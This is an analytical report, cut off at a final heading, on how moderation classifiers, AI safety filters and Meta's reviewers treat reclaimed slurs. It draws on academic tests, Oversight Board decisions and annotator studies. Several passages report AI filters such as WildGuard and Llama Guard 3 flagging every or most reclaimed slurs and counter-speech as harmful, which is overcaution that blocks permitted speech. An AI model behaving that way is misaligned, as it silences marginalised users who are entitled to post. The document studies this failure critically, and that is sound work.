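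Averages can also hide differences in subject matter. An account full of jokes about rival performers will score differently from one full of tour dates, even if the same person runs both. This complicates a finding by the computer scientist Rebecca Dorn, reported in Cohen's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024), that the less represented a gender group was, the higher its tweets scored for toxicity. Bias against the group's language is a plausible cause, and Dorn's team favours it, but the difference in scores alone does not show how much comes from the way people speak and how much from the classifier misreading them. HateCheck avoids this problem because its researchers knew the correct label for every sentence.

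### Newer classifiers and safety filters

Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day. The service is due to close in December 2026, and Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for new access or larger quotas after February. Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and it is not directly helping customers move to a replacement.

Perspective's figures from HateCheck and the drag queen study are therefore mainly of historical interest. Jigsaw's data outlast the service, however, because researchers still use Detoxify, a freely available classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw released for three public competitions.

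More recent tests suggest that Perspective's competitors share its main weakness. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to moderation services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google Cloud. They found that the services often relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. All five flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too much counter-speech, speech that challenges hatred and often has to quote it.

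The services also missed hate speech that used no slur, especially when it targeted LGBTQ people. One example of slur-free hate speech in the field's standard test data is the claim that people's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin, which is plainly racist but contains no word that usually marks abuse. The last row of the invented classifier's table shows the same pattern. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others, but all of them had this problem.

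Chance and Chang used their 300 posts to compare four filters built for moderation with four general-purpose language models. Neither type performed consistently better, though they had expected the general-purpose models to do so because they thought specialised training makes a model less flexible. GPT-4o was the strongest general-purpose model and ShieldGemma the strongest filter. Google made ShieldGemma from Gemma 2, a general-purpose model that was among the weakest systems in the test.

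The researchers used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, to compare the systems with community members. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse. Across all the posts, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. On the n-word, almost every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3, reached only 0.04. The systems agreed most with community members about the b-word.

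HateCheck's results for Perspective follow a similar order. Perspective correctly classified 11 of 15 reclaimed uses of the b-word and none of the 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word. Models may have more friendly uses of the b-word to learn from because such uses are common, but Chance and Chang can't establish the cause from their test. Black users bear the largest share of the errors.

WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, along with nearly all the derogatory ones. Its developers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, so testing it on standalone posts is somewhat unfair, but the result is still a reason for caution for any platform thinking of using it that way.

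Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed n-words and f-slurs at high rates, even though its written policy should allow them. The policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race, and Chance and Chang note that reclaimed use does neither. The model also usually put reclaimed and derogatory posts in the same category of harm.

The researchers also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts of the systems that accept them. This improved results for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but worsened them for Llama 3 and WildChat. For ShieldGemma, the researchers added a sentence to its policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation, and its F1 score for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

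The model's scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model had mostly become more lenient, not better at telling the two apart. Similarly, lowering the bias in the invented classifier would leave up both the niece's post and the one about the town with no dykes in it.

Chance and Chang's analysis of scores from OpenAI's moderation model shows that posts community members considered reclaimed often scored high for hate or harassment, while many derogatory posts with the b-word scored close to zero for hate. Their report that the model also gave written reasons for its decisions needs more caution, because it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of a model that returns only flags and scores.

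About half of the 300 posts came directly from Twitter and nearly all the rest from existing hate speech datasets, so they are not a random sample of what people write. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and a newer one might do better. But platforms are considering filters like the ones in this test as Perspective closes, and a platform that chose one without testing how it handles reclaimed slurs could easily pick one that flags every reclaimed slur.

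### From a score to a deleted post

None of these tests counted deleted posts, and the effect of a score depends on what a platform does with it. For this reason, Dixon and colleagues distinguish bias in a model from unfairness in its use. If a website deletes everything above a threshold, a model that overrates the toxicity of comments containing "gay" makes it harder to discuss gay life there. If the site uses the same model to choose which comments a moderator reviews first before publication, comments containing "gay" may be published sooner, which puts people who didn't use the word at a disadvantage. If the moderator publishes all the comments at once, the bias may not affect any author.

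Whether a post is flagged also depends on the threshold. Röttger and colleagues counted a Perspective score above 0.5 as a flag, while Chance and Chang used 0.7. The niece's post, at 0.73, would be flagged under both, but a platform that deletes only posts scoring above 0.9 would keep it up. Human reviewers may also correct the classifier's mistake or repeat it.

Researchers outside a platform rarely know its threshold or what happens after a flag. Platforms do remove posts containing reclaimed slurs. The Oversight Board, for instance, chose a case about such posts because of concern about over-moderation of persecuted minorities. But individual cases can't show how often removals happen, because they reach the public through appeals and complaints, and many users may give up instead.

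In *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) describes an experiment in which he reported a randomly chosen set of hateful Twitter posts and compared them with similar posts that he left unreported. Reporting made removal more likely. A version with reclaimed slurs would show how often a report gets a harmless post removed, but it would also mean deliberately getting innocent people's posts deleted, which is a good reason not to run it. Platforms could learn much of the same without harming anyone by having community members check a random sample of removed posts.

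### Saying less

People can respond to moderation even if they never have a post removed. *Is AI Censoring Us?*, from Emory University's Goizueta Business School, describes a study of this by two of the school's researchers, Ramnath Chellappa and Jonathan Gomez Martinez. In early 2020, as the pandemic sent people home, Twitter shifted much of its moderation to automated systems. The researchers collected 3.8 million tweets and replies that 2,751 users wrote between January and May, before, during and after the change. Of these users, 1,224 identified themselves as LGBTQ+ in their biographies.

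The LGBTQ+ users used reclaimed language 27% less when automated moderation was in effect. Chellappa says their language became "more vanilla". The words included "queer" and the b-word, which some LGBTQ people use in "reading", a kind of ritual teasing. Gomez Martinez argues that the loss is serious because this teasing builds community and prepares people for hostility from outsiders.

The study's causal claim depends on the timing. Twitter changed its moderation because of the pandemic, not because LGBTQ+ users had started to speak differently, so the change resembles a natural experiment. The other 1,527 users could serve as a comparison group, so that if everyone had become more subdued that spring, the researchers could subtract the common change. Goizueta Business School's article gives no details of the statistical model, so it is unclear how much of this the researchers did.

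The pandemic closed gay bars and cancelled drag shows and parties, which gave LGBTQ+ users in particular less to joke about. Some of the 27% could reflect this quieter social life, and even a good comparison group would not rule that out. That explanation would be much less likely if there were evidence that the words returned when Twitter's moderation changed back, while the venues were still closed.

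It is also unclear whether people wrote fewer of these words or Twitter removed more of them. The researchers worked from a listing of past tweets. If it left out tweets that Twitter had taken down, they couldn't tell the two explanations apart. Both would be bad for users, but they call for different remedies, since restoring posts deleted by mistake would help only with removals.

Jiménez-Durán's experiment gives some reason to doubt that removals alone make people more careful. He reported hateful posts, and the users who had written them were no less active afterwards and no less likely to post hate again. But someone who posts abuse may care much less about a deletion than someone teasing a friend would. A report about a single post is also a weaker signal than a change in how the whole platform works.

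Users also learn from what happens to others. In Griffin's interviews, queer Instagram users in Berlin described effects on their self-expression and social lives that went beyond the moderation of their own posts. The interviews concerned rules about sexual content, but the same thing could easily happen with slurs. A user who sees a friend's joke removed may start choosing other words before she loses a post of her own.

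The 27% figure is also specific to its time. Koo, Lukito and colleagues (2025) describe how Twitter dismantled much of its moderation immediately after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. The study supports the idea that automated moderation can make a minority's speech blander, but it doesn't show how people write on the platform today or how they would respond to newer filters.

### Black Twitter

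Black Twitter is an informal network of Black Twitter users who share jokes, news and political arguments. It has no membership list, and much of its conversation has no hashtag, so outsiders can struggle to tell where it begins. In *Re-imagining Virtual Communities*, Chance and Chang studied how the network's members regard the n-word and how a classifier treats it. Chance, who is Black and takes part in Black Twitter, explains how this shaped her assumptions.

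The survey covered only 12 Black social media users, all in their twenties, and Chance and Chang do not claim that they represent Black users generally. Eleven agreed that members of the group should be able to use the word if they choose, and ten said that outsiders never should. Seven knew outsiders who had used it. The respondents disagreed about who counts as a member. Some thought the word belonged to African Americans, because Americans had used it against them, while others extended it to the whole African diaspora.

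The researchers also ran 1,695 tweets containing some form of the n-word through Detoxify. The classifier generally gave altered spellings lower toxicity scores than the standard spelling, even in otherwise identical tweets, which suggests that it relies heavily on the word itself.

Chance and Chang see altered spelling as a way for Black users to keep talking to one another despite faulty moderation. They call this linguistic self-censorship, a term from research on TikTok that covers wordplay as well as attempts to avoid a penalty. Someone may copy a spelling because friends use it, without thinking about filters, so the practice is weaker evidence of fear than it first appears. It also doesn't help users who don't know about it, or who think they shouldn't have to disguise a word the rules allow.

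The researchers did not know who had written the tweets. Chance says she first assumed most people using the standard spelling were outsiders, apart from those using the word in an openly derogatory way. She later rejected this as a guess about race that also assumed Black users are never hateful. The study also did not measure removals. Detoxify's scores show how one classifier would rate the tweets, and Twitter may have left all of them up.

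The survey also suggests that a missing slur may not always be a sign of censorship. Five of the 12 respondents said they don't use the n-word at all. One wrote that it "should only be used by and in the company of Black folks", a condition that is hard to meet in a public post. A user with that view may leave the word out of her tweets because of who else might read them, not because of the classifier.

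## How platforms write and enforce exceptions for reclaimed slurs

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, allows people to use reclaimed slurs in public as long as their meaning is clear, but it has removed posts that met this condition. Several of the people who posted them appealed to the Oversight Board, which explained in unusual detail how the removals happened.

### Meta's rule

Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which covers all three platforms, prohibits content that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs". It defines slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" on the basis of a protected characteristic such as race, caste, sex or sexual orientation, often because of their history. The ban covers describing people as well as attacking them, so a post can break it without being unkind. For example, a niece who writes proudly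 about her dyke aunties needs an exception if Meta counts "dyke" as a slur.

Meta's policy has exceptions for people who repeat a slur to condemn it or report on it, and for people who use one "self-referentially or in an empowering way". These exceptions apply only "where the speaker's intention is clear". If the intention is unclear, Meta may remove the post.

This rule depends only partly on who is speaking. The exception for self-referential use does, but the policy does not say who can use a slur in an empowering way, so a straight ally could in principle qualify. Every speaker must make their intention clear, however, which can be difficult. The Pride organiser who wrote that the queers had taken over the park did not write "we" or say that she was proud. If "queers" were on Meta's list of slurs, a reviewer who went strictly by her words would have no grounds for an exception.

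Meta's requirement that users' intent be clear predates its policy update of 7 January 2025, according to Meta's own record of changes, although the Oversight Board has linked the requirement to that update, which also renamed the policy from "hate speech" to "hateful conduct". Earlier versions, including the one in force in 2022, required people to "clearly indicate their intent". If anything, the new wording is slightly less demanding, since intent can be clear without being stated.

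Other changes to Meta's policy have made its treatment of slurs look stricter by comparison. The ban on slurs was in the lowest of three severity tiers in 2022 and is now in the higher of two. The current policy also allows people to allege that gay or transgender people are mentally ill, which Meta justifies by citing political and religious debate. A post can make this allegation without an exception if it contains no slur, while a drag queen needs an exception to use the f-slur for herself.

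### The lists behind the rule

Meta's reviewers identify slurs from lists rather than by applying the definition to each word. Meta keeps a separate list for each "market", a combination of countries and languages or dialects. According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022), regional staff propose a word after studying how people use it locally, and they must collect and assess at least 50 posts that contain it. Policy staff then check the proposal. Meta audits the lists every year to see whether each word is still offensive, and it asks civil society groups for suggestions.

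The lists come with guidance on acceptable uses, which include clear self-reference, a harmless second meaning, discussion of the word, and uses that are "explicitly positive". When a post has too little context to show that it fits one of these categories, Meta leans towards treating it as a violation. Friends who tease each other rarely explain themselves, so this default will sometimes produce false positives even when reviewers follow their instructions.

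Separate lists make sense because a word can be an insult in one country and ordinary in another, but they can also be confusing. The Oversight Board's June 2022 decision, *Reclaiming Arabic words*, discusses "zamel", a word that people use against men they consider effeminate. After the Board took up a case about the word, Meta removed it from its Arabic list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, the part of north-west Africa where many people also speak Arabic. The Board could not tell whether Meta removed the word in a routine audit or in response to the case.

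The Board also could not tell where a listed word is banned. Meta had said that its prohibition on slurs is global but that it designates slurs market by market, so a Moroccan slur might be removed only in Morocco or everywhere. The Board asked for a public explanation, and in August 2022 Meta explained how a post gets flagged but not whether a removal applies worldwide. Meta sends posts to reviewers by region and language, giving more weight to language, so a post in French from Argentina goes to reviewers for French. If a post contains a slur from another language, Meta's software highlights the word for reviewers in every market.

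### How other platforms word the exception

Twitch, a live-streaming service, has a rule much like Meta's. Its *Community Guidelines* prohibit hateful slurs but allow some words as terms of endearment or in an empowering way "when such intent is clear". This exception, however, appears in a list of things that users may not do "regardless of your intent". Twitch's *Slurs Education Resource*, a training page for users, tells readers to put the impact of a slur before the speaker's intention and warns that other members of the speaker's own group may hear the word as a slur. One way to reconcile these statements is that a friendly intention counts on Twitch only if viewers can recognise it.

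Twitch also allows people to sing along to songs that contain slurs, if the song is not hateful and nobody combines the slurs with other demeaning content. The white fan who sang every word of a rap song could therefore upload her video there, although under most of the philosophical accounts her use of the slurs is either questionable or not permitted. Meta's policy has no specific exception for songs.

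BandLab, an online service for making and sharing music, bases its exception on the speaker's group. Its *Hate Speech or Ideology* permits "self-referential or reclaimed slurs by affected groups". Under this rule, the Black graduate could call herself the n-word, but the white drummer could not use it for his bandmate, even if the bandmate was happy with it. On Twitch, the drummer could at least argue that it was a term of endearment. BandLab's wording is closer than Twitch's to how many people think about these words, but whoever enforces it has to know or guess which group the speaker belongs to.

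TikTok used to have a similar exception. In December 2020, TikTok said in its *Community Guidelines* that it would remove all slurs unless they were reappropriated or self-referential, among other exceptions. It has since replaced those guidelines and announced another version for 24 September 2026.

How platforms enforce an exception matters as much as how they word it. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes software that searches text for variants of listed keywords, and other software that interprets the context of words that are only sometimes hateful. TikTok says it removes content automatically only when a violation is most clear-cut, such as nudity. Doubtful cases go to a person, so a reclaimed slur should usually get human review. On Meta's platforms, however, human review has often not been enough.

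### What happened to a protest poem

In January 2025 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, criticised feminists and what he called the "LGBT agenda" in a speech at the World Economic Forum. A few days later, an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem that attacked his government and people who stayed at home while its policies hurt others. The poem called on readers to protest, shortly before thousands of people marched through Buenos Aires. It was posted as eight images of plain text in a carousel, a single post that readers swipe through.

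The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* describes a post whose second image suggests that readers may feel unaffected because they are not a "puto, trava, woman, retiree or a student". "Puto" is a slur for gay men and "trava" is one for trans women, and LGBTQ Argentines have reclaimed both. The fourth image uses "puto" again, in a passage about people who say they have gay friends but won't protest on their behalf.

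About 1,000 people liked the post and nobody reported it. The next day, Meta's automated systems flagged the second image for human review, but not the fourth. The reviewer could see only the second image, which contained two listed slurs but none of the lines before or after them, and decided that it broke the rule. Meta deleted the image, left the other seven up, and put a strike on the user's account. The user appealed the same day, but a second reviewer upheld the decision.

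The user then appealed to the Oversight Board. After the Board selected the case, Meta's policy specialists read all eight images, restored the missing one and cancelled the strike.

While the image was removed, Instagram showed an incomplete poem. The word "puto" was still visible in the fourth image, so the removal did not keep it off the platform. The Board pointed out that deleting one image can distort the author's meaning, especially when readers can't tell that anything is missing. It suggested that Meta tell users when it has removed part of a post and let them change or delete the rest.

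Reviewers might still have removed the poem if they had seen all of it. Meta's internal guidelines define condemnation as denouncing or challenging a slur or hateful conduct, and the poem does neither explicitly. Meta's specialists nevertheless read it as using the language of anti-LGBTQ rhetoric to condemn Milei's government. The Oversight Board accepted this as a possible reading but emphasised that the poem also condemned people's indifference. It found that the post touched on several exceptions, including the one for empowering use, but didn't fit neatly into any. An ordinary reviewer would have needed to know about recent Argentine politics, and to be allowed to use that knowledge, to reach the same conclusion.

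Neither Meta nor the Board based its reasoning on whether the poet was gay or trans. Information about the author might have helped the reviewer, but the other seven images would have helped much more.

The Board recommended that reviewers be able to see every image in a carousel, even when the software refers only one, though it acknowledged that this could make reviews take longer. Instagram had offered carousels for more than eight years by then, so the Board also asked Meta to test its moderation tools before and after launching new types of post. Meta replied that its teams already assess the risks, and would not let the Board publish what Meta had said about when reviewers can see a full carousel.

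### Should reviewers judge intent?

The poem revived an older dispute over whether reviewers should judge what a speaker means. Meta does not ask its ordinary reviewers to "infer intent or guess at what someone 'is really saying'" because, it argues, guessing about hate speech "invites subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement".

This worry is reasonable, because a reviewer who guesses what a stranger meant may rely on assumptions about how people of a certain race or sexuality talk, as Chance at first did when she studied the n-word on Black Twitter. The reviewer might also recognise a joke from a familiar culture but miss the same kind of joke from another. If thousands of reviewers guessed this way, whether a post stayed up could depend on who reviewed it.

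The Board asked Meta how this fits with a policy whose exceptions depend on intent. Meta saw no conflict. It said reviewers do not infer an intention, but may consider one that is "clear on the face of the content". Its example was a post containing the words "I denounce the use of [slur]".

Few people state their intention outright when they write, especially in a poem. Since two decisions in 2021, one about Indigenous art and one about a satirical meme, the Oversight Board has maintained that users need not do so if the post as a whole makes their intention clear. It wants Meta to rely on reviewers' ability to interpret posts, give them examples of clues that can justify an exception, and let them consider local events. Meta and the Board both want visible evidence of intent, and they disagree mainly about how much of the surrounding context a reviewer may use as evidence.

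The case about Arabic words, from three years earlier, is the best evidence on this dispute because five reviewers looked at the same post. In November 2021, an Instagram account devoted to queer Arab culture posted a carousel of pictures, each showing a word people use against effeminate men. The caption, in Arabic and English, said the user had been called one of these words, did not condone their use, and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms". The post got about 9,000 views, and the first complaints arrived within three hours. The Oversight Board traced the reviews that followed.

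| Review | What prompted it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A report of nudity or sexual activity | No action |
| 2 | A report of sexual solicitation | Removed as hate speech |
| 3 | The user's first appeal | Restored |
| 4 | A report of hate speech | Removed again |
| 5 | The user's second appeal | Removal upheld |

All five reviewers spoke fluent Arabic, but Meta gave them detailed guidance only in English. Three of the five found a violation even though the user had stated their intention about as plainly as Meta could ask. Meta could not explain why, because it doesn't require reviewers to record their reasons.

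The case weakens Meta's argument, since limiting reviewers' discretion did not make their decisions consistent even on a post that included an explanation. But it does not prove that more discretion would help. The reviewers may have been in a hurry, and a rule that left more to interpretation could make them disagree more. Meta could test this by giving the same posts to two groups of reviewers, one under the current instructions and one with permission to use context, and comparing how often reviewers within each group agreed and how often they were right.

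If reviewers rely on stated intentions, a harasser could also try to protect an abusive post by adding "reclaiming this word" to it. Under the Board's position, a statement of intent should alert a reviewer to a possible exception but may not be enough to justify one.

A Meta employee happened to notice the removal and referred the post to an internal team, which restored it before the Board selected the case. The Board observed that this route mostly helps posts that Meta's staff are likely to see. It is much less likely to help people who write in languages other than English, have few followers in the United States, or belong to communities that are poorly represented at the company.

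In 2021 Instagram could not remove a single picture from a carousel, so each removal took down the whole post, which the Board called disproportionate. By 2025 Meta could delete one image at a time, and it removed the second page of the poem this way. However, the poem's reviewers were still judging one image without the others.

Meta's software found the poem, whereas users reported the Arabic carousel. The carousel's author told the Board that homophobic trolls regularly reported the account in large numbers. In 2025 Meta said it was relying more on user reports, and less on its own detection, to find hateful conduct. That change may spare posts like the poem, which nobody reported, but it does little to protect accounts that trolls already target.

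### Later removals

The Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (April 2025) concerns a video that a drag performer posted in May 2024. The performer, who is queer and trans, thanked the people who had helped with the show and called themselves a martyr, with an adjective formed from the f-slur. This is close to a textbook case of self-referential use, with a first-person speaker, a cheerful caption and a video of the speaker, but Meta removed the post and restored it only after the Board raised the case. The performer told the Board that the post helped them get bookings, so they could lose work as well as a means of expression when a post is mistakenly removed.

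The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (April 2026) describes a case in which Meta removed an image that contained no slur. The image was one of nine in a carousel that a Brazilian user posted in September 2025 about older lesbians whose relatives and neighbours had passed off their relationships as close friendships. Two of the other images contained "sapatão", a slur for lesbians that the user said lesbians like her were reclaiming.

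Meta admitted this when it restored the image, and added that the rest of the carousel used the word in an explicitly positive way. The removed image contained nothing that should have needed an exception. The reviewers of the poem had too little context, but this image may have been removed because of its context, if the cause was a slur elsewhere in the post. The Board does not explain how the mistake happened. GLAAD, an American group that campaigns on how the media treat LGBTQ people, said in The Advocate's *Meta mishandled lesbian content on Instagram* that platforms should train moderators to recognise how LGBTQ people express themselves, and that Meta should fix the problem across the whole company.

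Two months later, the Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covered five more removals together. The users had posted between April and November 2025, after the January update, which Meta had presented partly as a way to make fewer mistakes. Meta restored all five after the Board brought them to its attention.

| Country | Post | Meta's reason for restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | A podcast clip in which a trans drag queen describes their own walk and clothes with a Greek equivalent of the f-slur | The speaker uses the word for themselves |
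| Germany | A video by a Turkish speaker walking through Berlin, who jokes about shocking the city's Turks and uses a Turkish equivalent of the f-slur | The speaker uses the word for themselves |
| Ecuador | A comment that calls a friend "my cholo", using a word that has demeaned poorer Indigenous and mixed-heritage people | Ecuadorians often use the word with affection |
| United States | A rap battle in which a white rapper repeats a Black rapper's lines, with "cracker" in place of the n-word | The rappers use the words for themselves |
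| India | A Hindi video about Udaiya Chamar, a nineteenth-century revolutionary, whose name includes a caste slur | The video raises awareness of Dalit history |

Only the American post was in English. The German case also shows why market lists are hard to apply, since a Turkish slur posted from Berlin and aimed at a joke about Turks in Germany does not clearly belong to one country. In India, the word "chamar" has been an insult to Dalits, the communities treated as lowest in the caste system, but many Dalits now use it with pride. The word was also the revolutionary's name, so the user could hardly have told his story without it.

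Information about the account holder would not have been enough to decide all of these cases. In the Greek clip, a podcast guest used the slur, and Meta based its decision on what the guest said about themselves. In the rap battle, two performers of different races used different slurs in the same video. A system that looked up the uploader's identity could easily check the wrong person.

The comment from Ecuador shows a gap between Meta's public and internal rules. The user was greeting a friend, which is not self-reference and is hard to call empowering, but Meta allowed the comment because the context was positive. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) lists positive contexts, and posts that highlight historical realities, alongside the self-referential and empowering uses that the public policy names. Meta's 2022 explanation of its slur lists also mentions positive uses. But someone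 who read only the public policy would not learn that a friendly greeting can qualify, and might not think to mention it in an appeal.

### Appeals, audits and the missing error rate

The Oversight Board can order Meta to restore a post, but Meta only has to respond to the Board's broader recommendations, not follow them. In its decision about the satirical meme, the Board recommended letting users say in their appeal that an exception applies, which would help people challenge the removal of posts that use reclaimed slurs. Meta now lets people add context to appeals on Facebook and Instagram, but the Board counts this as only partial progress because Meta has not told it which countries and languages have the feature.

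The other recommendation is to prioritize human review of appeals that are based on an exception. In its report on the first half of 2025, Meta said it was still assessing whether this was feasible. Prioritizing these appeals would speed up decisions but wouldn't necessarily improve them. Human reviewers considered appeals over both the poem and the Arabic carousel, and in both cases the final appeal to Meta failed. The context a user adds can correct a mistake only if the reviewer sees it and is allowed to use it.

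These cases don't show how often Meta wrongly removes reclaimed slurs. The drag performance, the lesbian carousel and the five posts of June 2026 all led to summary decisions, a short form that the Board uses only when Meta has already admitted a mistake, so posts that Meta handled correctly don't appear among them.

For the same reason, we cannot conclude from the cases that Meta does worse in other languages than in English. Four of the five posts in the June group were in other languages, but Meta has users worldwide and the Board may have wanted a varied selection. The cases are better evidence of how mistakes happen. Similar failures recur over several years, so they are unlikely to be isolated. They include reviewers seeing only part of a post and users' stated intentions making no difference.

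Calculating an error rate would require data that the Board has been requesting from Meta since 2021. In its decision about Indigenous art, the Board recommended that Meta measure how accurately it applies the exceptions to its hate speech policy, including those for self-referential and empowering use. Meta objected that it had no easy way to find a sample of posts covered by the exceptions. It later carried out an assessment and gave the Board precision figures for the policy. The Board now considers the recommendation implemented.

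But high precision for the whole policy could hide frequent mistakes about reclaimed slurs. In 2022, the Oversight Board noted that Meta's routine accuracy checks did not separately measure whether reviewers could tell reclaimed slurs from hate speech, and said that Meta needed to examine the effects on particular marginalised groups.

In September 2024 the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish the results of its internal audits of both human reviewers and automated systems, in a form that allowed comparison between languages or regions. According to the Board, Meta first offered to share worldwide accuracy data with the Board in confidence, then postponed the assessment because it was changing how it enforced its policies. More recently, Meta said it had launched the first version of a new system for measuring precision and reviewers' performance. It said it would share data as the system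 matured, but had not done so by June 2026.

Meta's objection about finding a sample is weaker for slurs than for most kinds of speech, because it already has lists of the words. It could search its removals for those words and ask community members to check a random sample of posts from each market, although those members would not always agree.

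## Disagreement within communities about reclaimed slurs

A common proposal for improving moderation is to ask members of the targeted group to label posts, either to train a classifier or to check a platform's removals. This works best when group members mostly agree on the labels, but they often disagree about reclaimed slurs.

To label a post, developers usually ask several people, called annotators, and keep the majority's answer. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that follow a simple majority rule and nine that discard disputed posts. More than half of the datasets it covers give no information about who the annotators were, and only six report their sexual orientation. If two of ten annotators are gay, the other eight can outvote them on every post about gay people. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites earlier research arguing that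 a majority vote may be systematically wrong in this situation.

Group members and outsiders judge the same content differently. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated content about Asian people as less toxic. This is a good reason to ask members how they judge it. But a difference between two groups' averages doesn't show how much the people within each group agree.

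### Twenty-one annotators and 300 posts

Chance and colleagues measured agreement within groups using 100 posts for each of three words: the f-slur, the n-word and the b-word. They recruited annotators through three networks for people in AI research, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML. Each annotator chose a word that targets a group they belong to and labelled the 100 posts containing it. Twenty-one people finished the task, six for the f-slur, six for the n-word and nine for the b-word. (One passage in the paper swaps the f-slur and b-word numbers, but its tables count 900 answers per question for the b-word and 600 for each of the others.) Seven of the annotators also gave interviews.

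Annotators first assumed that the post's author was in-group and said whether the slur expressed pride, expressed comradeship or was not reclaimed. They also said whether the use was derogatory, whom the slur targeted, and in what context it appeared, such as a quotation or a joke, with the option of adding a second context. In the last two questions, they said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, first if the author was in-group and then if the author was out-group. They were told to answer from their own experience and not on behalf of their community.

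Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement by comparing annotators' actual rate of disagreement with the rate expected if they gave the same mix of answers at random. As with Cohen's kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. Researchers usually count 0.80 as high.

Overall agreement was 0.15 for the f-slur, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. These figures seem to be rough averages across very different questions. Annotators agreed most about whether a use was derogatory (0.19 to 0.33) and less about which kind of reclamation a post contained (0.05 to 0.18). Combining pride and comradeship into a single "reclaimed" answer hardly improved agreement, and for the n-word it fell slightly below chance. The annotators therefore disagreed most about reclamation, the label a developer would hope to get from them.

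Chance and Chang's test of moderation filters relied on community members' labels for posts with the same three words. If those members disagreed as much as these did, no filter could have agreed closely with all of them, and some of the filters' low scores reflect disagreement among the members.

The next table shows how often annotators wanted a post reported (calculated from Chance and colleagues' counts) and how much they agreed.

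| Word | Wanted a report, in-group author | Agreement | Wanted a report, out-group author | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-slur | 29% | 0.17 | 56% | 0.24 |
| B-word | 41% | 0.20 | 56% | 0.25 |
| N-word | 24% | 0.17 | 54% | −0.06 |

The author's group strongly affected what annotators wanted but had little effect on how much they agreed. Average agreement was 0.18 for in-group authors and 0.15 for out-group authors. This difference comes entirely from the n-word, whose annotators agreed very little about out-group authors. For the f-slur and the b-word, annotators agreed slightly less when they supposed the author was in-group. Someone can believe that outsiders should never use the n-word, as most respondents to Chance and Chang's earlier survey did, and still not want software to report every outsider who does.

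For the f-slur with an in-group author, an alpha of 0.17 means that two annotators picked at random would disagree about roughly 34 of the 100 posts, compared with 41 if they had answered at random. In the dataset behind *Jury Learning* (2022), by Gordon, Patel and colleagues, annotators from the general public disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether an ordinary comment was toxic. The posts and questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that these communities are not unusually divided. Still, sharing an identity did not produce the consensus that the proposal relies on.

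### Sources of disagreement

Some of the disagreement came from ambiguous posts, which annotators saw without a profile, thread or replies. One annotator took a tweet saying that b-words "want a lemonade moment so bad" as a reference to Beyoncé's album *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense, and they labelled it differently. Some posts used the b-word for a dog, or the f-slur in its British sense of a cigarette. Annotators left blank about 12% of the required answers for the b-word, compared with less than 1% for the n-word.

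More context would not remove all of the disagreement, because interviewees also related to the words differently. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-slur because they saw it as belonging more to cisgender gay men, so they counted themselves as out-group. The study had recruited them as a member of the LGBTQIA+ community, which shows that a broad category can put someone in the wrong group for a particular word. Another interviewee found the English f-slur more "chic" than the slurs in their own language. People interviewed about the b-word said older speakers mostly use it to demean women, while younger speakers are more likely to reclaim it.

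Chance and colleagues also trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict whether annotators wanted a post reported, and counted how often it used each feature. It most often used the author's supposed group, followed by features such as whether the annotator found the slur derogatory and whether the speaker aimed it at themselves. The author's group ranked first partly because each post went into the model twice with only that feature changed, so no other feature could account for a difference between an annotator's two answers.

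The model used the author's group more often than derogation for the f-slur and the b-word, and less often for the n-word. This count doesn't measure how much difference each feature made, and in the table above, the author's group changed people's answers least for the b-word.

A second analysis examined when an annotator's decision depended on the author's group. For all three words, this was more likely when the annotator saw the slur as an expression of pride. When a post discussed the slur itself, the author's group mattered more for the n-word and less for the f-slur. It also mattered much more when a post quoted the n-word, which fits Anderson and Lepore's view that a ban on a slur can extend to quotations. Chance and colleagues say that none of these results is statistically significant because the sample is so small, although their table marks several as significant. The results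 are best treated as ideas to test on more people.

### Perspective's implied author

The researchers then compared the annotators with Perspective API, which receives no information about the author. For each post, they measured the gap between Perspective's "identity attack" score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported. A gap of 0 would mean the two always matched.

| Word | Average gap, in-group author | Average gap, out-group author |
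|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| F-slur | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| B-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For the n-word, Perspective's scores were close to what annotators wanted for outsiders but far from what they wanted for Black authors. No post with the word scored below 0.40. Scores for the f-slur matched annotators' wishes poorly whether they imagined an in-group author or an outsider. Perspective handled the b-word best, but it still scored "I'm a big black b-word and I love it!" 0.55 higher than the share of annotators who would report the post from an in-group author, even though the speaker's attitude was obvious.

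This pattern matters more than the exact gaps, because an "identity attack" differs from a post that someone wants reported, and with six annotators, one person's answer moves the share by 17 percentage points.

### How far the findings generalise

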